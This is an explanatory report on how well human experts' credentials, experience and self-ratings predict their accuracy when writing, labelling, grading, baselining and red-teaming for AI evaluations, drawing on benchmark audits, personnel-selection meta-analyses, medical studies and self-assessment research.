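# How well credentials, experience and self-rated skill predict performance on AI evaluation tasks

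## What are human experts used for in AI evaluation, and how are they chosen?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can answer graduate-level physics questions or repair software, and whether it refuses to help build a weapon. Developers, governments and outside researchers use the results to compare systems and to decide what safeguards a system needs. Computers do much of the scoring, but nearly all evaluation depends on people. They write the questions, label the data, grade the answers, set the human scores used to interpret a system's score, and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Their judgements often serve as ground truth, meaning the answers or labels that evaluators treat as correct when scoring a system.

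Organisations usually choose these experts by credentials, which are checkable facts about their past such as a degree, a job title or years of experience. Some rely on what candidates say about their own skill, and some set a test. Poorly chosen experts make the evaluation of the AI system less accurate.

### Five roles and their errors

A question writer composes test problems and an answer key, a set of correct answers that does not depend on who takes the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), graders rejected a model's answers to 98 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that specialists wrote to test graduate-level knowledge. An audit traced 86 of those rejections to faults in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. If the accepted answers were all sound, the model's score rises from about 51% to about 93% when only valid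 questions are counted. A developer that plans to add safeguards once a system passes a certain score would add them too late if it relied on a key like that.

Faulty answer keys do not always affect results this much. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI auditor to examine 612 medical questions, most of which the leading models disagreed on or every model had missed. The auditor's objections to 125 of them stood. Removing those 125 raised each of twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order unchanged, apart from one tied pair. A faulty key may therefore have little effect on a ranking but still mislead anyone who relies on absolute scores, such as someone checking a model against a safety threshold.

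The faults are often mundane. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as an automatic grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". Question writers can catch some of their own mistakes by writing out full solutions. When contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to do this, several discovered that their original answer was wrong.

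An annotator labels data according to written instructions. In 2023, Janosch Haber and colleagues recruited 14 annotators to mark which of 15,000 social-media comments contained an online attack. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) present this case in *Who Annotates in NLP?* as an example of thorough reporting. Three annotators read each comment. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, and a two-to-one vote decided the label for the rest. If most annotators in such a project overlook attacks phrased in local slang, a moderation filter that also misses those attacks will match the labels and look safe.

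A baseliner attempts the same tasks as an AI system so that evaluators can compare the two. The evaluation group METR uses baseliners to measure a system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Slow baseliners make tasks look longer, so a system that completes them looks more capable than it is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave contractors some issues from METR's own code that its maintainers had already fixed. On the four issues with times for both groups, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, so the task length credited to a system that can do this job would depend on whose time evaluators used.

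METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so weak credentials do not explain the gap. They lacked familiarity with this codebase and its tools. Four issues is a small sample, and METR designs its main tasks to need little background knowledge. Still, METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could shift time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

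Other baseline errors understate AI ability. Kwa and colleagues, for example, timed only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The longest tasks often have no human baseliner. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks in METR's updated suite with an estimated length of eight hours or more have measured human times.

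A rater judges the quality, safety or correctness of an output, argument or proposal. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who grades chatbots' medical answers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Her grades are used for training, but raters do the same work in evaluations. Chiao looks for answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and a rater who missed them would rate a dangerous system as safe. Raters can also be inconsistent. When METR had people score solutions to its code issues, from 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for work ready to use, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91% and the contractors' at only 50–60%.

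A red-teamer looks for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it behave badly, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving weapon instructions it should refuse to give. A red-teamer who is less skilled than a real attacker may miss a weakness that the attacker would find, and the evaluator can't tell this result from one where the system has no weakness. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as set out in *AI Act Documents*, therefore commit to matching the skill of the relevant misusers at drawing out a model's capabilities.

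### Three signs of expertise

Evaluators most often identify experts by their credentials, but the credentials required vary a good deal. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research code, required annotators to meet two of three conditions: a PhD or several publications, at least two recent first-authored papers at leading venues, and experience as a reviewer or comparable standing. The European code's indicative qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of developing evaluation methods, or three years' work in a relevant field. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark of scientific claims, recruited 92 "domain experts" through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, by filtering for graduate degrees. The participants averaged about 2,500 approved submissions, but these need not have included any work in medicine or physics.

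A self-rating is a person's overall estimate of their own skill in a field. Evaluators often rely on self-ratings without calling them that. For example, the scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) received a list of ten papers and picked those they felt qualified to judge, then assessed each point in human and AI reviews of those papers for correctness, significance and evidence. Self-rating differs from item confidence, which is a person's stated confidence in one answer. Someone may overrate their knowledge of chemistry and still know which of their answers are guesses.

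Tested performance means a score on the work itself or on a similar task. Every expert for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had at least three years of practical experience. Each also had to pass a subject examination and complete a trial task under the real instructions, and a senior annotator reviewed the trial. Commercial suppliers use looser checks. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and uses an AI to interview applicants by video. It is unclear how closely such an interview resembles grading a medical answer.

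### Three criteria

To find out whether any of these signs works, a researcher needs a criterion, the measured performance that the sign is supposed to predict.

Accuracy against an answer key is the clearest measure of expert performance, but the key must be correct, and the physics audit shows that this can't be taken for granted. The measure also works only when someone already knows the answer. That is seldom true of the judgements evaluators most want from experts, such as whether a safety proposal would succeed.

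Experts chosen for their credentials do not always agree. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts with suitable research or industry backgrounds rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks needed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.54 on the first question and 0.51 on the second. Even close agreement would not have shown that their ratings were correct, because annotators can consistently apply a biased or oversimplified scheme, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*.

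Some judgements have no answer key when they are made but can be checked against later outcomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a trial of AI coding tools in which developers forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI help before they learned which condition applied. The forecast for that condition could then be compared with the time the issue took. Outcomes arrive slowly, though, and many evaluation judgements concern events that everyone hopes to prevent.

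The choice among the three measures can reverse a conclusion. For example, an expert who sees a flaw that all the others miss scores well on accuracy but badly on agreement.

### What researchers report about their annotators

The broadest evidence on practice comes from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. On a smaller set that people had also coded, the model matched the consensus the coders reached through discussion 79.9% of the time, while pairs of human coders matched each other 79.2% of the time.

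Reports covered recruitment for 90.4% of tasks and expertise for 86.5%. They mentioned any training of the annotators for only 18.7%.

The expertise figure is too high because the coding scheme counted expertise as reported whenever a task seemed to need none, such as judging whether a headline is attractive. Without those tasks, the count falls to 1,245 of 1,606, or 78%, and the share rose from 66% in 2018–2021 to 80% in 2022–2025. Even these numbers are uncertain, because human coders agreed on the level of expertise in only 52% of cases. The share of tasks with information on education more than doubled, from 22% to 47%, but the model was instructed to record education as reported whenever it coded the annotators as highly expert, so that rise adds little independent evidence. The sample also came from a search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which probably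 favours papers by researchers who take annotation seriously.

Over the same period, crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0%, while the share of tasks with highly specialised annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Results now depend more on whether specialists are as skilled as they are described to be. Papers seldom give readers a way to check this. The survey's categories cover screening and quality control, but none records how accurate the annotators were. Tasks in which people judge model outputs, which are the closest to AI evaluation, had poorer documentation than tasks that build datasets.

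Safety reports have had similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, would have developers state how many people set a human baseline, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from it.

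### Correlation, AUC, agreement and reliability

Studies of whether a credential predicts performance usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The number is hard to picture, so take two applicants for a rating job, one of whom has more experience. Suppose that experience and accuracy are jointly normal, which roughly means that each follows a bell curve and that the two rise together along a straight line with scatter around it. The applicant with more experience is then also the more accurate one with probability

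1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.1 gives about 53%, barely better than a coin. A correlation of 0.3 gives 60%, and 0.5 gives 67%.

The formula comes from geometry. If U is the applicants' gap in experience, their gap in accuracy is r·U + √(1 − r²)·V, where V is everything unrelated to experience. When U and V are scaled alike, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two gaps have opposite signs only inside two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges fill arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the remaining fraction is the probability above.

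A credential that correlates weakly with performance can still be worth using when hiring many people. If an organisation hires the top tenth of a large pool on a credential that correlates with performance at r = 0.3, those hired perform, on average, about half a standard deviation better than the pool. The correlation shrinks when a study includes only people who have already passed a selection, an effect known as range restriction.

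When performance is only success or failure, researchers often report the AUC instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who succeeded scored higher on the predictor than a randomly chosen person who failed, and 0.5 is equal to guessing. Suppose two baseliners with eight and three years of experience solve a task, and two with five and two years fail. Pairing each baseliner who succeeded with each who failed gives four pairs. The one who succeeded has more experience in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

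Raw agreement needs a correction for chance. Two annotators who each mark 95% of items "safe" at random will agree on about 90% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups, was 0.314 for the annotators of online attacks. Any two of them agreed on about 66% of comments, but chance alone would have produced about 51%. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure behind the figures for the 52 AI experts, applies the same idea to disagreement and can be used with missing ratings and graded scales. A plain correlation between raters is a less strict test than any of these because, as James notes, two raters can correlate perfectly while one always scores higher.

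Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects stable differences between people rather than chance. A five-question test has low reliability because one or two lucky guesses can reorder the candidates. Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. The correlation a study observes equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a perfectly recorded credential has a true correlation of 0.5 with skill, and the skill test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.35.

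## Do qualifications and experience predict accuracy in other professions?

AI evaluators seldom publish how accurate their experts were, so most evidence on credentials comes from older professions. Researchers have compared credentials in those professions with test scores, forecasts, supervisors' ratings and patients' outcomes. People trained in a subject can clearly outperform the public on it, but within a profession, the usual signs of seniority predict performance much less well than most people expect.

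### Status and accuracy among life scientists

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the experts whom colleagues regard most highly give the most accurate answers. The study ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. The organisers had picked them for relevant training and experience, but some were close to novices, while others had 40 or 50 years of experience or more than 200 publications.

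Participants first told the group about their training, experience and role. They then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on test questions about the workshop's topic. The test had 5 to 10 factual questions from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave a lowest and a highest realistic value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw everyone's estimates, discussed the differences as a group in most workshops, and answered again in private.

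People's ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers. Peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.84.

Burgman and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between experts' peer ratings and their error. The six correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative value means that higher-rated experts were more accurate. Burgman and colleagues concluded that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them.

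The data are too limited to support quite so firm a conclusion. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and one workshop of that size just missed the threshold, with a correlation of −0.441 after discussion. Most of the correlations were also negative, four of the six before discussion and five of the six after.

Burgman and colleagues did not pool the workshops, but their published figures make it possible. Fisher's transformation,

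z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

turns each correlation r into a number whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. Weighting each z by n − 3, averaging the six and converting back gives a pooled correlation of −0.19 before discussion, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.01. The result after discussion is −0.18, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.01. (The published correlations cover 117 of the 123 people.)

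These results are consistent with either a small advantage for high-status experts or none. If the pooled figure of −0.19 is right, the more highly rated of two experts is the more accurate one about 56% of the time, by the formula for pairs given earlier. At the favourable end of the interval, this rises to 62%.

The true relationship could be stronger, because scores from five to ten questions have low reliability. At a reliability of 0.4, for example, an observed correlation of −0.19 would correspond to a true one of about −0.30. The scoring method may add to the noise. Burgman and colleagues rescaled the answers to each question by the range of the group's estimates and took logarithms, so that one wild guess would not dominate a person's average. But a wild guess still affects everyone else's score. If the truth is 50 and two experts answer 40 and 100, their errors on this scale are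 0.07 and 0.23. If a third person answers 1,000, those errors shrink to about 0.004 and 0.022, so the question barely affects the difference between the two experts' average scores.

The published correlations also compare accuracy with peer ratings, not with credentials. In three of the six workshops, peer ratings barely correlated with degree level (0.02 to 0.07), so the weak link between ratings and accuracy there is little evidence about degrees. Even so, an organiser who invited only the most respected person would often have done badly. In nearly every workshop, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as that person or more accurate.

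### Forecasts about a reef and a pandemic

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and the discharge of a river. Monitoring data later gave the true values for 13 of them. The researchers scored each person's best guesses for accuracy. To measure calibration, they also rescaled everyone's ranges to 80% confidence and counted how many contained the true value.

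Most attributes, including age, nationality and type of employer, made no clear difference to either score. Professors and PhDs did about as well as people without those titles, and participants who had previously been asked for expert advice on the reef did about as well as those who had not. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had not, with a median difference of 15 percentage points, or about two of the 13 measurements. The number of publications made no difference. Hemming and colleagues compared at least eight attributes on three measures, so chance alone could easily have produced one such result.

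Men's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and women's 81%, against an intended 80%, although women also gave somewhat wider ranges. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts for the study. The imbalance may only reflect who works in the field, but it shows how nominations could favour a more overconfident group.

Years of experience had no important correlation with accuracy. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because Hemming and colleagues scored people separately in five subject areas, two of which had only one question each. Participants also had two weeks to answer, and some questions came with links to past data, so a careful newcomer to the reef could do well by looking up last year's figures.

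The reef study and the workshops compared people who nearly all had some relevant knowledge. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared experts with the public and found that the experts had a clear advantage. In April 2020 the researchers asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 laypeople for four predictions about the end of that year. Some of the laypeople struggled with the instructions, so the main comparison was between the experts and the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

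| By 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

Experts were more accurate than laypeople on all four questions. They were also better calibrated, though still badly overconfident. For each question, people gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth, so about three of their four ranges should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople.

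The experts' lead was smallest on deaths, the only outcome that officials counted directly. The answers used for scoring the other three outcomes relied on fatality rates estimated by epidemiologists at Imperial College London, so they came partly from the experts' own field. But that doesn't easily explain such large gaps on those questions. The typical layperson expected about 11 times as many deaths per infection worldwide as Imperial estimated, and the typical expert about twice as many. The experts were recruited through social media rather than sampled at random, so other experts may have done better or worse.

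### What predicts performance at work?

Employers have tested signs of skill on a much larger scale. For two decades, the standard summary was a 1998 paper by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which used meta-analyses (combined results from many studies) to list how strongly each selection method correlates with job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced many of its figures with lower ones. The last column of the table below converts the revised correlations using the formula for pairs.

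| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

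A work sample is a test that uses the kind of tasks done in the job. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant planned questions and score the answers against a guide.

The main reason for the revision was a mistake in correcting for range restriction, which arises here because employers have performance data only for the people they hired. Researchers correct for it by estimating how much hiring narrowed the spread of scores and adjusting the correlation upwards. If employers hire the top half of applicants on a test, the spread shrinks to 60% of its original size, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds.

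That is sensible when the employer hired people based on the test. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, point out that in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, who had been hired in some other way. Hiring by interview, for instance, narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores correlate. Different selection methods rarely correlate above 0.5, and at that level the spread shrinks by at most 10% unless the employer hired fewer than about one in ten applicants. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to all the studies.

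Estimates of how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance depend heavily on the correction for range restriction. In Hunter's studies, test scores had an average observed correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. Because those ratings are unreliable, he divided by the square root of their reliability (0.60), which gives 0.36. Correcting for range restriction raised that by 42%, to the famous 0.51. Sackett and colleagues left out the range restriction correction, added other studies and arrived at 0.31. A later meta-analysis of studies from this century, cited in their 2023 paper, found a correlation of 0.23.

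Other estimates changed for other reasons. The estimate for work samples fell because a meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced an older narrative review. The estimate for job experience changed because it now measures something different. The 1998 figure described whether employees with more time in their current job performed better, but an employer choosing between applicants needs to know whether experience gained before hiring predicts performance afterwards.

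Some critics of the revision argue that range restriction can be substantial even in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for cases where the employer hired very selectively on something that correlates above about 0.7 with the new test, which they consider rare. When they assumed fairly severe restriction in every study, their estimates rose by 0.02 on average and by 0.04 at most, so the dispute has little effect on the comparison between tests and experience.

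The evidence on education is poor. Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.10 for years of education, and Sackett and colleagues could not revise it because the original source gave too little detail. Years of education is also a crude measure, because it ignores what a person studied and how well they did.

A person's past can predict performance better than these figures suggest. Some employers use questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds and score each answer by how strongly it correlated with good performance among earlier employees. Sackett and colleagues estimate that these scores correlate with job performance at 0.38, close to the figure for job knowledge tests. When designers instead scored answers by their own reasoning about what should matter, the correlation was 0.22. A gap remained in 18 studies that scored the same questions both ways. Organisations that choose experts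 by a degree and a minimum number of years of experience rely on similar untested reasoning. They could do better by checking which facts about people correlated with accuracy in the past, but they would need performance records for many people.

All these correlations are averages, and results vary between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation for job knowledge tests is above 0.23 in 90% of settings. For experience, the figure is −0.07, so in some settings more experienced applicants probably do slightly worse. Most of the studies measured performance using supervisors' overall ratings, which can reflect teamwork and reliability as well as judgement. A job knowledge test could therefore predict accuracy on technical questions better than it predicts those ratings.

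### Prior experience

The revised figure for experience comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which combined 81 samples. Experience before hiring correlated at 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with whether people left. Restricting the analysis to relevant experience raised the correlation with job performance only to 0.07.

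Two partial exceptions were that prior experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, and that experience with the specific tasks predicted how well people did in training. Both results come from small subsets of the studies, but they are still relevant to evaluators, who often hire people for short projects in which everyone is new.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues offer an explanation in a London School of Economics blog post. A record of previous employment does not show how well the person did the work, and skill in one organisation may not carry over to another. For example, two programmers with ten years' experience look the same on paper even if one did much better work.

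### Grades and teaching

Grades reflect how well someone performed, and some evidence suggests that they predict more than a qualification alone. *Teacher Applicant Hiring and Teacher Performance* (Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues, 2016) followed applicants for teaching jobs in the public schools of Washington, DC, who took written assessments, had an interview and taught a sample lesson. The school district later used several measures to evaluate everyone it hired, across all grade levels and subjects.

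Undergraduate grades, interview scores and sample lesson scores all strongly predicted how effective teachers were. Teachers in the top quarter on a prediction combining such information performed about 0.65 standard deviations better than those in the bottom quarter. If predicted and actual performance are both normally distributed, that gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26. New teachers improved by less than half as much, 0.30 standard deviations, over their first three years in the job.

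By contrast, earlier studies that Jacob and colleagues review consistently found that teaching certificates and graduate degrees explain little or none of the difference in performance between teachers. A certificate shows that a teacher reached a minimum standard, so it cannot distinguish between applicants who all have one, even though their grades still vary.

The result is for one school district, and the gap of 0.65 is for the combined prediction, not for grades alone. Teachers' effectiveness is also a broader criterion than accuracy. But Jacob and colleagues accounted for the effects of selection unusually well. Applicants had to reach a fixed score at each stage, which made this easier, and the results held up under several methods of adjustment. Grades and screening scores were only weakly related, if at all, to whom the district hired.

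### Doctors' years in practice

Medicine provides the best-known evidence that performance can get worse with experience. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every outcome measured in 32 of them, and on some outcomes in another 13. It rose on every outcome in only one.

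All 12 evaluations that tested knowledge found that doctors with more years in practice knew less. One was a survey of 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in drugs that trials had discredited.

Only seven studies measured patients' health. The strongest covered about 39,000 people who went to hospital with a heart attack. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor graduated, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for the doctor's specialty and caseload. The standard error was 0.27%, so the increase falls just short of statistical significance.

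These studies do not show that practice itself makes doctors worse. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that older doctors differ from younger ones in several ways. They trained longer ago, standards may have changed since, their memory may have declined, and they may have specialised and lost broader skills. They have also treated more patients, which could offset some of this. Many of the evaluations judged doctors against current guidelines, which favours those who learned them as students. Choudhry and colleagues counted the results in each direction but did not estimate the average size of the decline, because the studies used too many different measures.

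Newer research is less discouraging. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* reviews 52 studies published between 2004 and 2020. It finds no clear link between experience and overall quality, but more experienced doctors provided safer care, particularly in surgery. *Physician age and patient outcomes* also reports mixed results. Younger surgeons had more complications in some studies, while limited data on non-surgical care showed lower mortality among younger doctors' patients.

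### When does experience improve judgement?

Long practice produces excellent judgement in some occupations and very little improvement in others. James Shanteau argued in *Competence in Experts* (1992) that much of this difference depends on the task, including whether it repeats and whether the expert gets feedback. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two requirements for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

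Weather forecasting meets both requirements, and Burgman and colleagues cite it as a field in which judgement improves with experience. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. If it rained after only fifty of a hundred such forecasts, the forecaster can correct for this by giving lower probabilities. Weather patterns also recur, so what a forecaster learns this year is still useful the next.

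The same reasoning may explain why experience seems to help more in surgery than in the rest of medicine. A surgeon often learns within days that an operation has gone wrong. But a doctor who doesn't prescribe aspirin to patients with heart disease may not learn from daily work that this habit is out of date, because most of these patients would be fine for a long time either way.

People can also develop expertise without feedback. The experts who forecast the pandemic had never practised on one like it, but they were still more accurate than the public, probably because they knew more about how infections spread and how deadly they tend to be. They were poorly calibrated, as one would expect of people with this knowledge but little practice in judging how far to trust their own forecasts.

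Experts who give one-off advice get hardly any of the feedback that forecasters get. Suppose a government asks an ecologist whether an imported insect will spread. It may take ten years to find out, and if the government bans the insect, nobody ever will. The next request will probably concern a different species in a different climate, so even a clear result would be of limited use. After thirty years, the ecologist may have advised on dozens of cases without learning how often the advice was right. A doctor who grades a chatbot's medical answers is in much the same position, because there are no patient outcomes to check the answers against.

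## How accurately do people rate their own skill?

Psychologists, educators and medical researchers have compared people's self-ratings with their measured performance in thousands of studies. On average, people who rate themselves higher perform better, but the relationship is weak, and its strength depends a good deal on the skill and the question asked.

### The average correlation

In 1982, Mabe and West combined 267 correlations from 55 studies, covering abilities including intelligence, athletics and management. The mean correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the correlations followed a bell curve, about one in eight would be negative, meaning that people who rated themselves higher tended to do worse. Small samples probably account for some of the spread.

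*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) averaged 22 meta-analyses, including Mabe and West's, and again found a correlation of 0.29. All but one of the 22 fell between 0.09 and 0.39. By the formula for pairs, a correlation of 0.29 means that the person with the higher self-rating performs better about 59% of the time. Measurement error explains only part of the weak correlation. In the ten meta-analyses that reported results both ways, correcting for it raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35.

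Self-ratings are even less useful for estimating one person's ability. Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are*, found a correlation of 0.33 between people's estimates of their cognitive ability and their test scores, based on 154 correlations from 41 studies. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone who guesses that everybody is average will typically be wrong by about 15. Using people's self-estimates reduces that error to

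15 × √(1 − 0.33²) ≈ 14.2 points.

To bring it below five points, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

Doctors are a closer comparison for the experts who grade technical answers. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated patient or a supervisor's assessment. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relationship or an inverse one, and 7 showed a positive one. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately.

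In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated their understanding of terms used in evidence-based medicine, then explained the terms to an interviewer who did not know their ratings. Their explanations rarely showed as much understanding as they had claimed, and never showed more. In another study, though, doctors who rated their own language and cultural skills highly also tended to get better ratings from patients.

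The count of 13 against 7 probably understates how accurately doctors rate themselves, because small studies can easily miss a modest correlation. In one of the 13, trainee doctors rated their ability to appraise a research article critically, and their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with their test scores. There were only 62 trainees, and with that number a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. The meta-analysis of medical students that Zell and Krizan include found an average correlation of 0.22, which is weak but positive.

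*Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004) reports that other people sometimes predict a person's performance better than that person does. But asking colleagues does not reliably correct for inaccurate self-ratings. In the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, peers' ratings closely followed self-ratings, so they added little independent information.

### What makes self-ratings more accurate?

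Some of the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan reviewed compared different kinds of questions and tasks.

| Comparison | Higher correlation | Lower correlation | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the skill | Specific: 0.28 | General: 0.18 | 7 |
| Familiarity of the task | Familiar: 0.32 | Unfamiliar: 0.26 | 2 |
| Complexity of the task | Simple: 0.32 | Complex: 0.20 | 2 |
| Measure of performance | Objective: 0.30 | Subjective: 0.22 | 4 of each |

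The first row has the most supporting evidence. A basketball player can estimate fairly accurately how often they make free throws, but they can answer "How athletic are you?" by thinking of whichever sport they play best. Similarly, a scientist can answer "Are you an expert in biology?" by thinking of the area of biology they know best.

The higher correlation for objective measures is much less certain. The four meta-analyses that used only objective measures had correlations between 0.09 and 0.63, and objective measures come out ahead only because of the highest, which was for language skills. The other three average about 0.19, below the figure for subjective measures.

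People may rate their language skill unusually accurately because they get so much feedback when they speak. Someone who orders a meal in French soon finds out whether the waiter understood. Self-ratings were least accurate for skill with nonverbal signals, such as telling from a person's face whether they are lying, where their correlation with performance was 0.09. People make such judgements all the time but seldom learn whether they were right. If two people are compared, the one with the higher self-rating is more skilled about 72% of the time for language and 53% for nonverbal signals. Taking a test without seeing the result hardly seems to make self-ratings more accurate, since they correlated with performance at 0.29 when given after the test and 0.27 when given before.

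Naming a comparison group also makes self-ratings more accurate. Freund and Kasten explain that a scale running from "low" to "high" encourages people to compare their own abilities with each other. A student who is excellent at mathematics and very good with words may rate her verbal ability as low, although it is well above average. Rating herself against other students at her school avoids this, and she knows those students well enough to make the comparison.

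Mabe and West's analysis also pointed to other conditions that favour accurate self-ratings, including anonymity, practice in self-evaluation and the expectation that someone will check the rating against an objective measure. An organisation hiring chemists could apply some of these findings at almost no cost by asking candidates how well they would do compared with other PhD chemists at finding errors in synthesis instructions, and telling them that a test will follow.

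Self-ratings can correlate well with actual scores and still be wrong on average. If everyone overestimated their score by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect. Such an overestimate is harmless when an organisation only wants the best ten applicants, but it matters when the rule is "answer only if you are an expert", because some unqualified people would then rate themselves as experts and answer.

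### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning asked people to judge their own performance on tests of humour, logical reasoning and English grammar. The lowest-scoring quarter put themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, which *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes as an overestimate of 50 points. The best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning thought the low scorers overestimated themselves because people need much the same knowledge to do a task as to judge how well they did it. For example, someone who doesn't know that "between you and I" is a mistake won't notice it when rereading their own writing.

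Critics object that two effects can together produce this whole pattern even if everyone has equal insight into their own skill. One is regression to the mean. People with very low scores have, on average, had some bad luck on the test, and people with very high scores some good luck, so both groups would score closer to the average on another test. The other is the better-than-average effect, which is most people's tendency to rate themselves somewhat too highly.

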